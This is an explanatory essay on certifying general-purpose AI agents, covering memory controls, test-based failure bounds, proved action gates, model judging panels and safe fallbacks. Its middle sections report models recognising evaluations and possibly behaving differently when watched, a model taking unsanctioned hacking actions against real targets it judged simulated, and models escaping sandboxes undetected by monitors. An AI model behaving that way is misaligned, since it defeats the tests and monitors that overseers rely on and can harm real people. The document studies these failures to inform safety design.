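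*Read-only memory* lets the agent use stored notes but not add any. This stops the buildup that Al-Tawaha and colleagues measured, though any harmful combination already in the notes remains. Testers also still face many contexts, because an agent that retrieves five of 500 notes can select them in about 255 billion ways. The agent cannot learn from new work until someone updates the notes.

With *reviewed memory*, a person or another program approves each new note. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends controls on writing, retention, retrieval and deletion. Retrieval matters because a reviewer who reads notes one at a time could reasonably approve both severance emails. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that examines the retrieved notes together with the request before the agent answers. It caught 97 percent of violations in the medical office and 98 percent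 in the university office, but judging from its reported scores, roughly half of its alarms were false. Blocking every flagged answer would therefore make the memory much less useful.

A prompt that warns the agent about its memories takes fewer resources, but in experiments by Shao and colleagues it restored only some of the refusals that had been lost. *MemEvoBench* (2026), which tests agents with misleading memories and noisy tool results, also finds that fixed warnings are not enough.

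An *approved skill library* is closest to a list of certified modes, because engineers can test each skill before the agent may use it. Shao and colleagues gave agents built on eight models 25 pairs of tasks, in which a tool the agent wrote for the first task could be dangerous in the second. On average, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5 percent of cases. In 34.5 percent of cases the tool itself was vulnerable, and in 31 percent the tool was sound but the agent used it without the necessary checks. This suggests that approving tools individually would address only the failures caused by vulnerable tools, which were slightly more than half of the total.

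Approval also has to come from someone other than the agent. When Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in popular software projects, the highest rejection rate among six models was just 7.28 percent. An explicit instruction to assess safety raised that rate to only 69 percent.

A *fixed tool set* prevents the agent from adding tools, but how much this restricts the agent depends on how narrow the tools are. A tool that looks up an order can do little else. A command line lets the agent write and run almost any program, so fixing the tool set hardly limits what it can do. Narrow tools make agents less useful on tasks nobody anticipated, which are often the reason for using a general-purpose agent.

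### Is context just another input?

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative distinguishes sharply between memory and learning. In its view, a model that recalls a user's name is looking up information, and its weights don't change. An operator can delete a stored document that proves harmful, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. This would imply that context is ordinary input, which testers can cover with a representative sample, as they do for other software.

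Stored text is easier to inspect than weights, and testers can save a context and run it again, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did. Testing on a sample of letters also works well for a model that sorts incoming letters and retains nothing from them, provided that future letters resemble the test letters. Deleting a note is less reliable once an agent has used it to write summaries or skills, because those remain.

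The argument is weakest where the agent writes its own future input. The contexts it will meet depend on what it does after release, so testers cannot draw a representative sample beforehand. In Shao and colleagues' 40 cases, models without memory took no unsafe actions, but this did not show whether the same models would be safe with memory. The argument would also apply to a learning flight controller, whose gains are "just input" to a fixed program, yet calling them input doesn't reduce the number of gain values to test.

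Operators could instead treat each saved state of the memory as a new configuration and test it before the agent uses it. The difficulty is deciding how often to test. Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested after every 200 interactions, but the refund agent went from safe to unsafe within ten.

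## What could be certified in a general-purpose agent

An operator could create a fixed mode by freezing everything that shapes an agent's behavior: the weights, the system prompt, the tools and the notes it may read. Nobody can yet prove how a large language model will respond to every request, so a certificate for this mode would have to rest on test results. Engineers can still prove some properties of the ordinary software that surrounds the model and controls what the agent can do.

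### What a clean test record shows

Suppose the agent fails a task with unknown probability $p$, and testers run $n$ independent tasks without a failure. The chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1 percent. One failure in those tests would raise that upper bound to about 0.16 percent. The risk is greater for long tasks. If the failure rate is 0.1 percent per action, almost one in ten 100-action tasks will contain a failure.

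A failure rate of 0.1 percent is a million times aviation's one in a billion, although an hour of flight is not the same unit as one use of an agent. Showing that an agent meets the aviation rate would require 3 billion tests without a failure. This is more feasible for software, because 10,000 copies of an agent running one-minute tasks could finish the tests in about seven months. But a person or program would have to judge all 3 billion results correctly, and the count would restart whenever the developer changed the weights or the prompt.

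Switching between modes requires more tests. Ten modes have 90 ordered transitions, and testing each transition 3,000 times would take 270,000 tests, on top of 30,000 for the modes themselves. Testers would also have to vary the moment of the switch, since a model that takes over after 200 actions starts in a very different situation from one that takes over after two.

### Tests that the model recognizes

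The $3/n$ rule assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. That assumption fails if a model can tell that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, and behaves differently as a result. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

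In the worst case, a model always behaves well when it suspects a test. Suppose such a model passes all 3,000 tests but suspects a test in 96 percent of them. Only the other 120 give evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. The upper bound on its failure rate in those conditions is 3/120, or 2.5 percent, which is 25 times the 3/3,000 that the testers thought they had established.

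A model that considers whether it is being tested may not act on that thought, and the evidence on whether models do so is incomplete. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. The post criticizes Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how much the awareness changed behavior, or in which direction. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's research, says that models sometimes performed differently depending on whether someone was monitoring them.

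A model can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network but left its internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues repeated the exercise in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

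They recommend that evaluators count bad behavior as important evidence even when the model has reasoned that nothing in the test is real. Good behavior is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains this.

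### Proving the code around the model

A proof avoids the sampling problem because it covers every input. Suppose a shop's agent can issue refunds only through a *gate*, a small program that checks each proposed action before carrying it out. The gate keeps a running total $T$ for each customer account and allows a refund $x$ only if

$$x > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad T + x \le 100$$

If $T$ starts at zero, it can never exceed £100, because the gate rejects every refund that would take it higher. This holds for any sequence of requests, including requests from an agent that an attacker has manipulated.

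Engineers could prove similar properties of permissions, for example that no sequence of tool calls opens the payroll files. They could also prove that a selector never activates a mode outside the approved list. If the selector relies on a classifier, the proof can cover what the software does with the classifier's output, but not whether that output is correct.

Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described how Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Claude wrote 180 million lines of proofs, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). A computer checks these proofs mechanically, so nobody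 has to trust Claude's reasoning.

The proofs cover 239 entry points, where automated testing tools feed data into the libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that the compiled programs exit normally, without a crash or memory error. They apply to inputs under 64 megabytes and to a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system.

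A program that never crashes can still do the wrong thing. If the refund gate read pounds as pence, it would approve refunds 100 times too large and exit normally. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes these *logic bugs*, which break the unwritten rules of how a program should work and rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. To rule them out, engineers have to write down the rules and also prove that the program follows them.

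The written rules may also be incomplete. The refund proof would still hold if a customer opened ten accounts and collected £1,000. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes choosing the rules and the model of the system. Their employer sells verification services, but the refund example supports their argument. They discuss a developer who had Claude formalize the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, and got 16 sets of fixes from a few short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus welcome the fixes but note that finding bugs this way does not prove the code correct.

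### When a gate's safety argument survives a new model

A proof about the refund gate stays valid if the shop replaces its agent with a newer one. This is not true of every gate. Many run a statistical test on each proposed action, for example by estimating its risk. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, show how retries can defeat such a test. Suppose the gate wrongly approves 5 percent of harmful actions. If an agent proposes ten different harmful actions, one after another, the chance that at least one passes is

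$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

With 50 attempts, the risk is 92 percent. Agents normally try something else after a rejection, so this can happen without bad intentions. The calculation assumes that the gate's errors are independent. If the gate made the same error on all ten actions or on none, retrying would not raise the risk.

Wan and colleagues' remedy is for the gate to work out a complete set of permitted actions, using only information that the agent cannot manipulate. Every action in the set must keep to the safety rules and leave the fallback able to take over. They prove that a limit on unsafe approvals holds for every possible agent exactly when it also limits the chance of an error *anywhere* in the set. Over a whole run, the chance of breaking a safety rule is then at most

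$$\Gamma + \sum_t \varepsilon_t + \eta$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the chance that the gate's estimate of the situation is wrong at any point, $\varepsilon_t$ is the chance that it computes the set wrongly at step $t$, and $\eta$ is the risk that remains in the design evidence, including the evidence for the fallback. If $\Gamma$ and $\eta$ are each 0.1 percent and fixed rules compute the set without error, the total is 0.2 percent. If the computation instead has a 0.01 percent chance of error at each step, 1,000 steps add 10 percentage points to the total.

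As with a Simplex architecture, the operator can replace the model without repeating the safety argument. But the agent must be able to act only through the gate, and the gate must not skip a check because of something the agent writes, such as a claim to be very confident.

A gate can't make up for missing information. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent that needs to free disk space and finds a backup folder named "active". The agent assumes the folder holds backups in progress and decides to delete the contents, which are the database's only restore points. The command is valid and the agent has permission to run it.

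Let $\alpha$ be the chance that a gate approves this deletion, and $\beta$ the chance that it rejects a similar deletion that is harmless. Wan and colleagues prove that

$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1$$

where $\delta$ measures how different the two cases look to the gate, from 0 (identical) to 1. If they look identical, a gate that approves no more than 1 percent of the dangerous deletions must reject at least 99 percent of the harmless ones. The operator can give the gate more information, or the agent can choose an action that is safe in both cases, such as moving the folder to other storage.

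The theorem takes the set of safe actions as given. Two inequalities define this set for refunds, but nobody knows how to compute it for replies to a customer's email.

### Letting other models judge the action

Where no rule defines the safe actions, an operator can have AI models judge each proposal. He and Yu built a gate of this kind for changes to cloud computing systems. A panel of two to seven models with different specialties votes on each change, and riskier changes need a larger panel. They compared it with simpler gates in invented scenarios:

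| Gate | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The agent reviews its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel of copies of one small model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Panel of different models and specialties | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The copies gained little from voting because they tended to make the same mistakes. When He and Yu simulated a diverse panel whose members always failed together, it approved 8.4 percent of unsafe changes.

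The 0.3 percent figure comes from only 120 unsafe scenarios, each run five times. If repeated runs of a scenario usually end the same way, even a perfect score would be consistent with a true failure rate of 2.5 percent. He and Yu prove that no change can go through without valid votes from the right panel, provided the gate and its cryptographic keys are secure, but they do not claim to prove that the votes are correct.

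A judging gate's error rate can also change with the agent it judges. AISI had models try to escape from a simulated *sandbox*, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. 凤凰网 reports that in the least protected sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The model, tested without safeguards, refused in 64 percent of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16 percent of all runs. An operator who had measured the monitor's reliability on earlier models would have badly underestimated the risk from the new one. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected.

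In narrow fields, engineers can replace much of this judgment with written checks. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to evaluate advice to operators of industrial plants. A model might correctly diagnose a loss of cooling in a chemical reactor but recommend an action that relies on a faulty sensor or exceeds its authority. ADMITBench therefore checks the action separately from the diagnosis, and the action must pass every check on evidence, hazards, authority, procedure and physical consequences. The first release covers one reactor and one distillation column. It shows how to write such checks but includes no results for any model.

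### When every step passes and the plan fails

An agent with £1,000 to book a trip might buy a £700 flight. The purchase is within the budget, so a gate that checks one payment at a time approves it. But if the cheapest hotel costs £400, the remaining £300 won't cover it. To catch this, the gate would have to check whether the rest of the trip would still fit the budget after each purchase.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* tests such a check in simulated drives. The researchers inserted faulty commands, such as skipping a required checkpoint or entering a forbidden zone, and ran each design 108 times. With no protection, 44 percent of the missions succeeded. A Simplex design that monitored collisions and road edges had the same success rate and detected none of the mission faults. Checking whether each command left the mission achievable raised the success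 rate to 73 percent.

The success rate rose from 52 percent when the check predicted one step ahead to 72 percent when it predicted four, and longer predictions added almost nothing. In drives without faults, the four-step version rejected about 8 percent of workable commands.

The method also worked with a learned driving policy, raising success from 28 to 75 percent in 36 runs. This was possible because the mission was defined by listed checkpoints, mapped zones and a fuel budget. A gate has no comparable way to compute whether a plan for a request such as "improve our customer service" can still succeed.

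### What a safe fallback is for an agent

In the driving experiment, 30 missions failed despite the mission check. The check was late or absent in only nine of them. The fallback, which slowed the car and kept it in its lane, activated in all 30 but could not prevent the failures. Detecting a bad plan is of limited use without a good alternative. An agent has four obvious alternatives: stop, refuse, ask a person, or hand over to a simpler model.

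Refusing is often safe before work has begun, unless the request is urgent. ADMITBench counts "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as valid actions, so an agent doesn't lose points for asking when it lacks evidence or authority. But people respond slowly, and He and Yu warn that reviewers who see dozens of harmless requests an hour start approving them carelessly. A simpler model, like the fallbacks that Anthropic uses for Fable, responds at once but has to understand a situation that another model created.

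Stopping can do harm, even though it seems the most cautious choice. Suppose a company wants to move a million customer records from an old database table to a new one. Its agent copies each record and then deletes the original. After 400,000 records, a gate detects a problem and stops the agent. Software that reads the old table now cannot find 400,000 customers, and software that reads the new one cannot find the other 600,000. Refusing to continue leaves the damage in place. If the agent asks a person for help, the damage lasts at least until they respond, which takes 12 minutes if the wait matches the median that He and Yu assume for an on-call engineer. A simpler model taking over would first have to work out which records had moved.

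For a small change, the database can group the steps into a *transaction*, which takes effect completely or not at all. A large migration may run too long for that. The agent can instead do the work in an order that keeps the old table usable:

| Step | What happens if the agent stops afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1. Create the new table | The company's software keeps using the old table |
| 2. Save every new change to both tables | The old table stays complete |
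| 3. Copy the existing records and compare the tables | The old table stays complete |
| 4. Make the software read from the new table | The operator can switch back, because both tables are current |
| 5. Delete the old table | Only a backup can restore it |

Stopping is now a safe fallback throughout the first four steps, which serve as a recoverable region. Engineers can test this directly by interrupting the migration at each step. The gate needs to request human review only once, before the deletion, and a person is more likely to review one request carefully than a million. The drawback is extra storage and slower updates while both tables are in use.

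Some actions have no reversible version. An agent can delay an email or save it as a draft, but nobody can undo the email once the recipient has read it. He and Yu's gate includes irreversibility in its risk score, so a deletion goes to a larger panel than a change that is easy to undo.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its limits

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose proofs about an AI system's effects on the world, not just about the code around it. Their approach has three parts:

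- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The braking car in the Simplex section is a small example. Its world model is the equations of motion, its specification is to avoid the obstacle, and the proof shows that the car can always stop in time. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a £59 million program, Safeguarded AI, to develop the idea. The original plan was to build an AI "gatekeeper" that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents in areas such as energy networks.

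Critics object that nobody can specify harm in open settings. The assistant in the previous section had read only accurate emails and still promised an employee £20,000 in severance pay. To forbid that promise, a specification would have to define who may promise what on a company's behalf. A rule against misleading customers would need a world model that predicts what each customer already knows and will infer. If the world model is wrong, a valid proof gives no protection, as with the car on the wet road.

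AI-written proofs reduce the work of verification, but people must still choose the world model and the specification. Critics doubt that anyone can get those two parts right, so the proofs do not answer their objection.

Supporters reply that narrow domains can be specified, and the refund gate and the migration support this. Specifying even a narrow domain takes expert work, however. Misra and colleagues warn that a mistake in a plant's written procedures or safety limits can produce a misleading verdict, and that passing their checks does not certify a model or a plant as safe.

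A general-purpose agent could read and propose anything, as long as its payments, deletions and machine commands pass through gates that engineers have proved correct for those actions. The gates would leave much of what such agents do uncertified, because the agents also write to people. For example, a message that persuaded an employee to delete an old database table by hand would bypass the gate on deletions.
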